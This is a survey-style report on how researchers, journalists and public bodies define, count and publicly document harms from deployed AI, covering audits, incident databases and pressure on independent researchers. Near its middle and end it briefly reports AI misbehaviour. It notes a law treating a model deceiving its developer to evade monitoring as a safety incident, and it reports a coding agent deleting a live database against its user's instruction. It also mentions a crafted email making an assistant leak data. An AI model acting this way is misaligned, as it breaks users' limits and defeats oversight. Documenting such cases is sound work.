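# Assessing and publicly documenting the harms of deployed AI systems

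## What counts as a harm from an AI system

AI systems screen job applications, match faces for the police, steer cars and talk with people about their troubles. University researchers, journalists, campaign groups and some public bodies investigate whom these systems hurt once they are in use, how badly and how often, and publish their findings. They often work without help from the companies concerned. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count*, merged three public collections of AI failures and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Whether that is a large number depends on what one counts as a harm.

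### Harm, incident, hazard and risk

A harm is a setback to the interests of a person or group, caused by the design, deployment or use of an AI system. *What Comes After Harm* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and credits it to Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg had already based his account of the limits of criminal law on the same core idea in *Harm to Others* (1984). An interest is anything a person has a stake in, such as health, income, liberty or a good name. On this view, people can be harmed without knowing it. If a hiring program rejects an applicant for a bad reason, she has lost a chance at a job even if she assumes a better candidate got it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) instead refers to "adverse lived experiences", which describes humiliation well but doesn't easily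 cover a loss the person never notices.

For the events in which harm happens, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has proposed a shared vocabulary. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of these sorts:

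- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The list covers psychological harm under health, financial loss under property, and damage to a person's reputation under rights. Harms count whether they result from misuse or malfunction. In the same vocabulary, an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses count as hazards. Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences, so a chemical plant poses a greater risk in a crowded district than in an empty one.

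The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, uses a wider definition of an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define it as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. "Alleged" means that the editors record what a lawsuit or newspaper claims without ruling on it. "Near harm" lets in events where the system set off a chain that would readily have hurt someone had nothing outside the system intervened. Dangers that nobody has yet tied to an event go into a separate category, the "issue". Applied to examples from the guide, the two vocabularies sort events like this:

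| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sends money to a scammer who used a cloned voice | Incident | Incident |
| A bank employee stops the same transfer | Hazard | Incident |
| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Arguably a hazard | Usually not an incident |
| A paper shows that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack | Hazard | Issue |

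The bank shows what is at stake. Suppose that scammers with cloned voices target 40 customers in a year and that staff stop 30 of the transfers. The OECD's definition gives 10 incidents and 30 hazards; the database's gives 40 incidents. The next year, better-trained staff stop 38 out of 40. Now the OECD count has fallen by four fifths while the other has not moved at all. The falling number tracks what customers lost and the flat one tracks how often criminals tried, and someone who reads only the word "incidents" in a headline cannot tell which it is. (A strict reader could add that a badly frightened customer has suffered psychological harm, which would turn some of those hazards back into incidents.)

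Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that lawmakers have mostly chosen narrower terms. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, also counts it as a "critical safety incident" when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

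The unit of counting can matter even more than the line between harm and near harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with American users in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database held 12 matching entries, six of which concerned individual people. The OECD's news monitor returned 77, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. Their own estimate, based on usage figures and data that OpenAI had published, was about 4 million conversations. In OECD terms, these conversations are hazards until someone comes to harm, because a bad reply puts a person in danger. Nobody knows what share of the replies led to injury.

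### Three ways of sorting harms

Shelby and colleagues, most of them at Google, read 172 articles and frameworks and grouped the harms they found into five kinds.

Representational harms are demeaning or distorted portrayals of social groups, as when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women. Allocative harms are losses of money or opportunity, as when an advertiser's targeting hides housing offers from people of one race. Quality-of-service harms arise when a product works worse for some groups. Shelby and colleagues cite speech recognition that got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, so Black speakers have to change how they talk or stop using it. Interpersonal harms include loss of privacy or control, harassment through technology, and damage to health and well-being. The last kind, social system harms, affects whole societies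 and includes disinformation and data centres' water use. One product can cause several of these harms at once.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues sort evaluations into three layers. Evaluations at the capability layer test the system alone, for example by measuring how often it states falsehoods. Those at the human interaction layer study people using the system, including who believes the falsehoods and in what setting. Those at the systemic impact layer examine how very widespread use affects institutions, markets or the environment, for example whether the public loses trust in news. A high rate of falsehoods in a laboratory test does not by itself establish harm, because harm also depends on whether anyone relies on them. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations that existed by October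 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides the most detailed scheme. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains with 24 subdomains. One domain covers discrimination and toxic content. The others cover misinformation, breaches of privacy or security, deliberate misuse, problems in how people interact with AI, damage to society, the economy or the environment, and failures of the AI systems themselves. A companion scheme records whether a human or an AI system caused each risk, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

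### One case under all three

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the chatbot isolated him from his family and became his suicide coach. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1192*, with "allegedly" in the title. The OECD's monitor also classifies it as an incident, in *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), because the death is real and the system allegedly contributed to it. The two organisations therefore handle a disputed cause in much the same way, although they differ on near misses.

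If the allegation is right, the case is an interpersonal harm under Shelby and colleagues' scheme, of the subtype "diminished health and well-being". This classification focuses on the person and what he lost. It also distinguishes his death from a complaint that chatbots portray mentally ill people badly, which would concern a representational harm.

Under Weidinger and colleagues' layers, the case raises three questions. The first is whether the model gives dangerous replies to test prompts about self-harm. The second is what happens to a distressed teenager over months of conversation. The third is whether, with hundreds of millions of users, people in crisis now turn to a chatbot when they would once have called a helpline. A company could pass a test on the first question without learning anything about the other two.

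The case fits two of the MIT subdomains. Subdomain 1.2, exposure to toxic content, includes harmful advice and encouragement to act on it, and subdomain 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use, includes emotional dependence on a system. A coder who may assign only one label has to decide which mechanism caused the harm. That choice affects the remedy, because toxic content suggests better filters, while dependence suggests changing features that keep a lonely user talking and that the company may value.

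Researchers can also combine the schemes. Allmendinger and colleagues used the MIT subdomains to label the kind of harm in each of their 9,001 incidents and the layers to label where it arose, and drew on Shelby and colleagues' categories to group results. Language models assigned the labels. Agreement between two models was high for the subdomain (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance) and lower for the layer (0.73 to 0.80), so small differences between layers in such data are somewhat suspect.

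### Providers, deployers and audits

A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital that licenses a diagnostic tool. One company can be both. The distinction matters because a provider can retrain the model, while a deployer controls how it is used. A police force that deploys face recognition, for example, decides whether a match alone is enough for an arrest. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU AI Act, which does not count a private person chatting at home as a deployer. The AI Incident Database's editors use the term more loosely. They listed hackers who exploited an AI system at Meta as deployers alongside the company, so a count of deployers from the database includes criminals as well as firms.

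An audit evaluates an AI system against a stated question or standard in order to hold someone to account. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add that an audit must have a definite target and be independent of the team that built the system, which excludes an experiment on a toy model that the experimenters trained themselves. They call an auditor "internal" if it has a contract with the organisation it audits, so a consultancy hired by the company is internal and a newspaper is external. External auditors choose their own targets, but they risk retaliation and struggle to get data.

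Auditors usually identify a possible harm, choose a standard, measure the system against it, and report the results to the people who can act on them. The standards range from broad ethical principles to numerical thresholds such as the American four-fifths rule for hiring, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign of discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Birhane and colleagues found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability they aim for.

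### Studying a product in use

Before release, a developer tests a model under controlled conditions for failures that somebody has thought of. Testers can see inside the system, repeat a trial exactly and fix a fault before it reaches anyone. But Sidhu and colleagues argue that testers cannot anticipate every attack or use that the public will come up with.

A deployed product is a model plus filters, memory, age checks, default settings and a business model, and the company may change any of them overnight. Some users are children or people in crisis, and some effects appear only after long exposure. Mengesha and colleagues note that chatbots' handling of self-harm can get worse over long conversations, which a test with single prompts would miss. Providers monitor their own products, but their monitoring has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which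 people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An outside researcher who studies a product in use can see what happened to someone, but usually has poor access to the system and little control over the conditions.

### The objection that anything can be a harm

A fair objection to this work is that people can call anything they dislike a "harm". The categories above range from death to a feeling of not belonging, and every widely used product annoys or offends somebody. If all of that counts as harm, finding that a product "causes harm" doesn't distinguish it from any other widely used product. Psychologists have debated a similar problem with their own terms since 2016, when Nick Haslam named the widening of terms such as trauma and abuse "concept creep". Shelby and colleagues themselves observe that practitioners often speak of harms without specifying who or what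 is harmed.

A study must name the interest that was harmed, the person affected and the baseline for comparison. For example, speech recognition has a 35% error rate for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Measured against white speakers' rate, the higher rate sets back Black speakers' interest in being able to use a service with ordinary effort. But the same product may still benefit them compared with having no speech recognition at all. Both statements can be true, so a study that leaves out the baseline lets readers pick the one they prefer. Atherton and McGregor also set a minimum threshold, telling editors in their guide to leave out ordinary inconvenience and general criticism of a product, and to ask for a documented consequence beyond the malfunction itself.

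Identifying the victim and stating a baseline still involves value judgments. Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluation is never neutral, since someone has to decide what counts as "safe enough". But a reader who rejects a stated baseline can substitute another and check whether the finding still holds, which is much harder with a claim of harm that has no stated baseline. This approach works best for harms to identifiable people. When the damage is to public debate or trust in institutions, the victim is everyone and the baseline is a society that nobody can observe, so the objection that harm depends on values still largely holds. Excluding these harms for that reason would be a mistake, because a count restricted to discrete events with named victims will miss them however large they are.

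### How the field formed

Christian Sandvig, Kevin Hamilton, Karrie Karahalios and Cedric Langbort published "Auditing Algorithms" in 2014, and Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica published "Machine Bias" in 2016. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harms. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published "Gender Shades", Virginia Eubanks published *Automating Inequality*, and Safiya Noble published *Algorithms of Oppression*. A 2021 paper by Sean McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database, and that December Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

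## Who does the research and who pays for it

A researcher's employer or funder largely determines which data they will see and how freely they can publish. Seven employment and funding arrangements are common.

| Position | Access | Freedom to choose questions and publish |
|---|---|---|
| Company employee | Internal data, colleagues, products before release | Managers approve both |
| Auditor hired by the company | Whatever the contract grants | The contract fixes the scope, and the client may control the report |
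| Academic with industry money | Sometimes company data, under an agreement | Formally free, but may want the next grant |
| Foundation-funded institute | Mostly the public product | Free of the company, but has to keep its funders |
| Journalist | The public product, leaked documents, insiders who talk | Editors and lawyers decide what runs, and the story has to interest readers |
| Campaign group | Mostly the public product | Picks its own targets, within its cause |
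| Affected community | First-hand knowledge of what happened to people | Picks its own questions, but often lacks money and technical help |

### Degrees of independence

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, places evaluations on a scale of low, moderate and high independence. (The Center, an American civil liberties group, takes donations from technology companies and foundations.) An evaluation's place on the scale depends on who picks the systems and questions, who controls publication, and whether the researcher hopes for more work from the company or similar ones. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor under contract "internal", but Bogen's scale is more useful for judging a particular study because it separates contracts that protect the auditor from those that don't.

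Company staff usually have low independence. They can examine a product before launch, look inside it to find out why it fails, and test a remedy. But they need approval to pursue a question or share a result, and company lawyers may discourage them from writing findings down in case a court later demands the documents. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own tests. Employees' incentives also differ, since a product team gains from a quick launch while an internal audit team may gain from preventing an expensive mistake. Outsiders can also have low independence. METR, a research organisation that has tested models in partnership with leading AI companies, has warned against treating that work as meaningful oversight.

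Auditors under contract tend to have moderate independence, and two audits of hiring software show how much the terms matter. HireVue, which sold automated assessments of video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and the report did not disclose how far the company had influenced the wording. Pymetrics paid academic researchers through a grant to their university before they delivered results. The researchers published the contract, the audit protocol and the budget. The company could remove proprietary information from their paper, but the contract did not let it treat the findings as proprietary.

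Even so, other scholars criticised the pymetrics audit for an apparent conflict of interest. The contract gave the researchers more freedom to report their findings than to choose what to examine, since they reviewed one system against definitions and metrics fixed in advance. Academic researchers can report honestly on everything a company agreed to let them examine and still miss the most important harm.

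Journalists, academics without company ties, research institutes and advocacy groups are the most independent researchers. They often work as adversaries of the company whose product they study, sometimes without its knowledge. They usually can't study a product until it is on the market, when it may already have hurt people. They also see only the product's outputs, so they might not discover that a hiring system relies on stereotypes if their statistical test for bias can't detect them. The company might also change the system before anyone can repeat the study.

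A legal settlement can give a reviewer both access and independence. When Meta settled a US government case over discriminatory housing advertisements in 2022, it had to engage an outside reviewer to verify its compliance reports. Meta proposed the reviewer, but the government could object and ask the court to choose another. The agreement also listed the information Meta had to hand over. A judge could enforce this access, but it covered only the metrics that the two sides had negotiated.

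### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

The best-known dispute over company research concerned a paper about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict words. Timnit Gebru joined Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 the two wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They warned about the energy that training consumes, the prejudices in text taken from the internet, and datasets too large for anyone to document. They also warned that people mistake fluent text for understanding. By "stochastic parrot" they meant a system that strings words together by probability without reference to what the words mean.

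Gebru later told the Associated Press, in *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), that she and her co-authors wanted their paper to warn against a rush to ever larger models. Google, then her employer, already used such models in its search engine, so it had a commercial interest in the paper's subject.

Google asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions for staying, and on 2 December 2020 she wrote on Twitter that the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that she had resigned. According to Dean, Gebru had demanded to know who had reviewed the paper and said that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave, and Google had accepted her resignation. In both accounts, Gebru raised the possibility of leaving and Google decided that she would leave at once.

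Dean also objected that the paper reached internal reviewers a day before the submission deadline, when Google required two weeks. He said it discussed the environmental cost of large models but disregarded later research on making them more efficient, and raised the problem of bias but left out recent work on reducing it. He added that Google had approved dozens of other papers by Gebru, her Google co-authors or both.

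These objections are ordinary and may have been right. A conference reviewer who made them would probably have asked for a longer discussion of the literature. The paper passed outside peer review and appeared in March 2021. But when a reviewer's employer sells the technology the paper discusses, outsiders cannot tell whether the paper was blocked for its quality or to protect the business. That also hurts the company, because readers have less reason to believe the favourable papers it allows.

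Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents. It also reorganised its AI ethics teams. Gebru told the Associated Press that the paper would not have attracted much attention if the company had kept her.

### DAIR and foundation money

Gebru announced the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on the first anniversary of her departure. The institute promised research rooted in communities and free from large technology companies' influence in its founding statement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021). She wanted people affected by AI products to help decide what researchers study and whether a given system should be built. The institute started with $3.7 million, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group*. Its funders included the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations,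 the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center.

One early project used aerial images to study how apartheid still affects land use in South Africa. Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a township, built the dataset. The analysis suggested that in one region densely populated by poor people, most vacant land became housing for the wealthy between 2011 and 2017. Gebru told Communications of the ACM, in *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, that this kind of work is very hard to publish in machine learning or computer science. Her interviewer explained that one of Sefala's biggest innovations was a method for building a dataset, rather than an algorithm. An institute that does not depend on such publications can still do this work.

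Another DAIR researcher, Milagros Miceli, studied people who label data for AI companies in Argentina and Bulgaria. The workers in Bulgaria were Syrian refugees who received instructions in English, although most of them spoke Levantine Arabic. A client who saw only their error rate might have blamed carelessness for errors caused partly by the language barrier. In 2024 Miceli and colleagues launched the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which labellers and content moderators in Kenya, Venezuela, Germany and elsewhere investigated their own workplaces with money and support from an institute.

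In a Guardian article quoted by Tech Brew, Gebru wrote that the technology leaders who push out critics also "control big philanthropy". She added that if she offended a potential funder, she and her colleagues could lose their jobs. Her worry has some basis, since one of her funders, the Kapor Center, was founded by Mitch Kapor, who made his fortune in software. Most of DAIR's early grants were unrestricted, so it could spend the money as it saw fit. This reduces a funder's influence while the grant lasts but does little to reduce it when the grant is up for renewal.

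DAIR planned to earn money from consulting on AI ethics so that it would depend less on any one foundation. Gebru also told Communications of the ACM that the institute was exploring services it might sell, though it had no concrete plans. But a consulting client may also be a company whose products need investigating. An institute with this conflict could refuse clients in the industries it studies or publish its contracts, but either choice would reduce its income.

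### The case against outsiders

Companies complain that outsiders draw broad conclusions from small samples. Someone who collects 50 disturbing chatbot conversations does not know whether they are 50 out of 1,000 or out of a billion, what the model's safety filters blocked, or whether the company has since fixed the fault. Bogen accepts that people without inside access can overlook important risks or misread what they find.

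This objection is stronger against some claims than others. Fifty conversations can prove that a product sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not how often. Outsiders can sometimes measure a rate without the company's help. "Gender Shades" tested commercial face-analysis products and found that error rates differed by gender and skin tone. The researchers credit the study with leading three major providers to reduce the differences substantially. When a company does hold the missing figure, it can release it, and its objection carries less weight if it keeps the figure secret.

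Critics also say that campaign groups need to find harm. Donors give to organisations that fight a danger and newspapers report alarming results, so a study that found nothing wrong would bring in little money or coverage. A group can also choose prompts or examples that make a product look bad without falsifying anything. The same suspicion can fall on a research institute such as DAIR, which declared at its founding that it aimed to counter the industry's influence.

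Campaign groups have an incentive to find harm, while companies have the opposite incentive and much more money. Biased studies from the two sides do not average out to a sound one. Both should publish their prompts, their scoring rules and every result, including the harmless ones, so that readers can check the work. A study whose authors release everything deserves more trust, even if they have an obvious motive, than one from a neutral-looking body that releases only a percentage.

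Evidence from medicine supports the worry that funding influences findings. In a 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The review concerns company money in another field, and does not show how strongly donors push campaign groups towards unfavourable conclusions.

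### Pressure from governments

Public money could free researchers from depending on companies and private donors, and Gebru and Bogen both recommend more of it. But governments can also punish research they dislike. In 2023 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. The Observatory lost its funding and leadership under pressure from the inquiry and private lawsuits, and wound down. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in his opinion in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026), a case about a newer form of government pressure.

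On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans. US law lets the secretary exclude a foreigner whose entry could have serious consequences for foreign policy. The law generally forbids exclusion over lawful speech, unless the secretary personally finds that a compelling interest requires it. An internal memorandum gave examples of the policy's targets, such as officials who threaten people with arrest over posts on American platforms.

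In December the State Department applied the policy much more widely. It sent consular officers a cable instructing them to search the work histories of people seeking H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire foreign staff. The officers were to seek a refusal if they found involvement in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety" (the work of keeping abuse off a platform). Those categories cover many jobs at AI companies, as well as the work of the outside researchers who study those companies.

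Then, on 23 December, Rubio barred five people from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk about the duties of the platform X under European law
- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies social media and chatbots
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation
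- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German charity that helps victims of online abuse

Ahmed already lived in the United States as a permanent resident. Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier. On 25 December, a court temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association with about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026, after its members had begun to withdraw from public work. Some asked the coalition to take their names off its website, and some declined to put their names to its report on the state of the field. Others stayed away from its 2025 meeting in Berlin because they feared that border officials would not let them back into the United States. The coalition split its next annual meeting between the United States and a location abroad, at a cost of tens of thousands of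 dollars. Much of this evidence comes from the coalition's director and members, who wanted to win the case, but they described specific decisions and expenses.

The government argued that the policy protects free speech. It said the policy applies to people who help foreign governments censor Americans, not to people with no such connection who argue for content moderation. It also argued that it was regulating conduct rather than opinions, that courts owe the executive deference on immigration, and that researchers who stayed silent did so voluntarily.

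Boasberg agreed that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. But its lawyers could not connect the private researchers and charity leaders on the December list to any such power. When he pressed them, they replied that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five cases, although the State Department had announced them as examples. Boasberg also said that a foreigner who campaigned for less moderation would have no similar reason to worry. He concluded that the policy probably discriminates by viewpoint, which the First Amendment almost always forbids, and suspended it on 14 July 2026 while the case continues.

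The parties have since argued over what the order covers, and the judge partly granted the coalition's request to clarify it. The coalition's lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute keep a public list of the case's filings, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), which showed no appeal by the government as of late October.

Judge Loretta Preska in New York dismissed Ahmed's own suit on 8 September 2026, according to the Reuters report *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026). She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals court decision left her without jurisdiction to hear them. She kept the order against his detention in force for five business days so that he could appeal. On 10 September his organisation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate,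 announced in *We will not be silenced* (2026) that it had asked her to extend this protection, but did not mention an appeal.

The two decisions are compatible, because Boasberg ruled on a policy and expressly left individual visa and deportation decisions alone, while Preska did not decide whether the government had violated Ahmed's rights. Even after a court suspends a policy as probably unconstitutional, a foreign researcher in the United States against whom it was used may still have to find another court to hear the case. A research group can reduce the danger by having a citizen present the findings or by keeping part of the team abroad, but neither step helps a permanent resident whose name is already on the work.

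### Auditors paid by the company they audit

The US government is also encouraging AI companies to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to do so by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline implements a September accord, whose commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

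Auditors hired by the company they audit may see internal records that no journalist or campaign group could get, but on Bogen's scale they usually have moderate independence at best. Even an auditor with full control over the report may soften it to win the next contract, either from this client or from another company following the audit. There are only six clients of this size, so an auditor who loses one has few comparable clients to turn to.

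A field experiment in Gujarat, India, measured this effect. Factories there had to hire private auditors to check their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan followed 473 plants for two years. At about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

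Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors on the new terms were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

AI auditors may be harder to keep honest than pollution auditors. A second engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again. Where there is no agreed test for an AI harm, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, a lenient auditor can choose an easy test and report the result accurately. Random checks would catch a false result but not a badly chosen test, so an outside body would need to review the audit plan before the work starts.

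Bogen recommends fees that do not depend on the findings, less company control over publication, and protection for whistleblowers who report improper audits. She also suggests limiting the other services auditors can sell to the same client, since an auditor with a large consulting contract has more to lose than the audit fee. Outsiders could check most of these terms if the six companies published their audit contracts, as the researchers who examined pymetrics did with theirs.

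## Finding harms in incident databases, complaints and user reports

Few outsiders ever see a company's own logs, which would be the best place to look for harms that nobody has measured yet, so researchers start from existing reports such as news stories, complaints and forum posts. These reports exist only when somebody notices a harm and speaks up, and many people never do.

### How the three main databases work

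According to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, only three databases try to collect publicly reported harms from AI in general. They are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in links. Mengesha and colleagues counted 4,932 submissions from 123 named contributors and another 934 from anonymous ones. Most contributors had simply come across an article about something going wrong. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to handle a submission like this:

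1. Save the article as a "report", with its full text, author and date.
2. Ask whether it describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, and harm or near harm, all with adequate evidence. The system has a causal role if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it.
3. Search for the event in the database. If it is already there, attach the new report to the existing record, even if the report concerns a lawsuit or recall that came much later.
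4. If the event is new, open a record with a cautious title, a short neutral description and, where possible, the date on which the harm occurred.

Editors can also file a separate event as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. The database held just over 750 incidents when its editors wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported that the numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gave the number of underlying reports in May 2026, which works out at about four per incident.

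The OECD's monitor uses language models for most of this work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". The monitor takes in the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the majority label, so an "incident" becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a danger. Another model writes a title and summary, and compares the new entry with the ten most similar ones in the monitor to determine whether to merge them.

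The overview gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, about 10 and about 30. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 entries in spring 2026, and the OECD's listing had about 17,048 by mid-September, which suggests roughly 20 a day. Automatic screening can be lenient. In one entry, the model classified an account of job losses as an incident even though its note described the account as "unverified and anonymous".

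The AIAAIC Repository, which Charlie Pownall started in 2019, takes its name from "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a manually curated collection. Because it accepts controversies, it could include a public dispute over a planned system that has not yet harmed anyone. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison, lists the fields that each database recorded. AIAAIC gave the year, country, sector and operator, while the AI Incident Database also had fields for start and end dates, the developer and the system's level of autonomy. Someone matching entries between the two may therefore have to rely on little more than a company, a country and a year.

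### One event, many entries

Suppose a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. Newspapers report it the next day, a regulator opens an inquiry three weeks later, and the patient's family sues in the autumn. The AI Incident Database would have one record with three or more reports attached. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably become separate events. Unless the similarity check catches them, the monitor would list the same incident three times. Such duplicates partly explain why so few of the monitor's matches for chatbots and self-harm were individual cases.

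A single record can also cover thousands of people. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 has one entry for Discord's automated moderation reportedly banning more than 8,000 users by mistake, and one for scammers sending a Florida couple a fake picture of their missing puppy. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many harmful conversations lay behind the 12 self-harm records for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and it estimated between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of them came from two records, one of which concerned a statement by OpenAI about its users.

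### Which harms never become entries

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to be counted in an incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and pass the record on. The report must then be collected for the database and fit its definition of an incident. The losses compound at each filter. If 80% of cases get through each one, 26% reach the database, but if half get through each, under 2% do. Two equally common harms could therefore differ seventeenfold in the count.

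Language is one reason for the difference. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, accounted for at least 15 of the 148 incidents added in those three months. Nothing suggests that AI does unusual damage there. The local news had already covered the incidents, and other small countries presumably have similar ones that no editor has looked for.

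Sudden and dramatic events are also more likely to be noticed. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user can go viral within hours. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Even a sudden harm may take years to surface if it happens inside an institution. In May 2026 the AI Incident Database added an arrest from June 2021, in which Maryland police allegedly relied on a face recognition lead to detain the wrong woman.

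The database's rules make slow harms even harder to see. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a statistical disparity as an "issue" if the source identifies no particular events. The incident count would therefore include a newspaper story about one customer but not a careful study showing that a product fails one group twice as often as another.

Prominent companies get more coverage than obscure ones, and the amount of coverage changes over time. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A rising incident count may therefore partly reflect how much journalists write about AI.

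### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built a narrower collection, the Agent Incident Registry, for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email or a company's files. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' disclosures and court records as well as the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record includes a supporting quotation and distinguishes harm that happened from harm shown to be possible. For example, in July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing, which counts as harm that happened. Researchers' demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data counts as possible harm.

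The registry also shows that such data can easily mislead. In the 336 records where a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because most records about assistants come from security researchers who reported a flaw before anyone exploited it, whereas many of those about autonomous systems come from failures and attacks in real use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for this difference in sources, the share of records with real harm was between 34% and 45% at all four levels of autonomy, though some of the groups behind that adjustment contain only one or two records.

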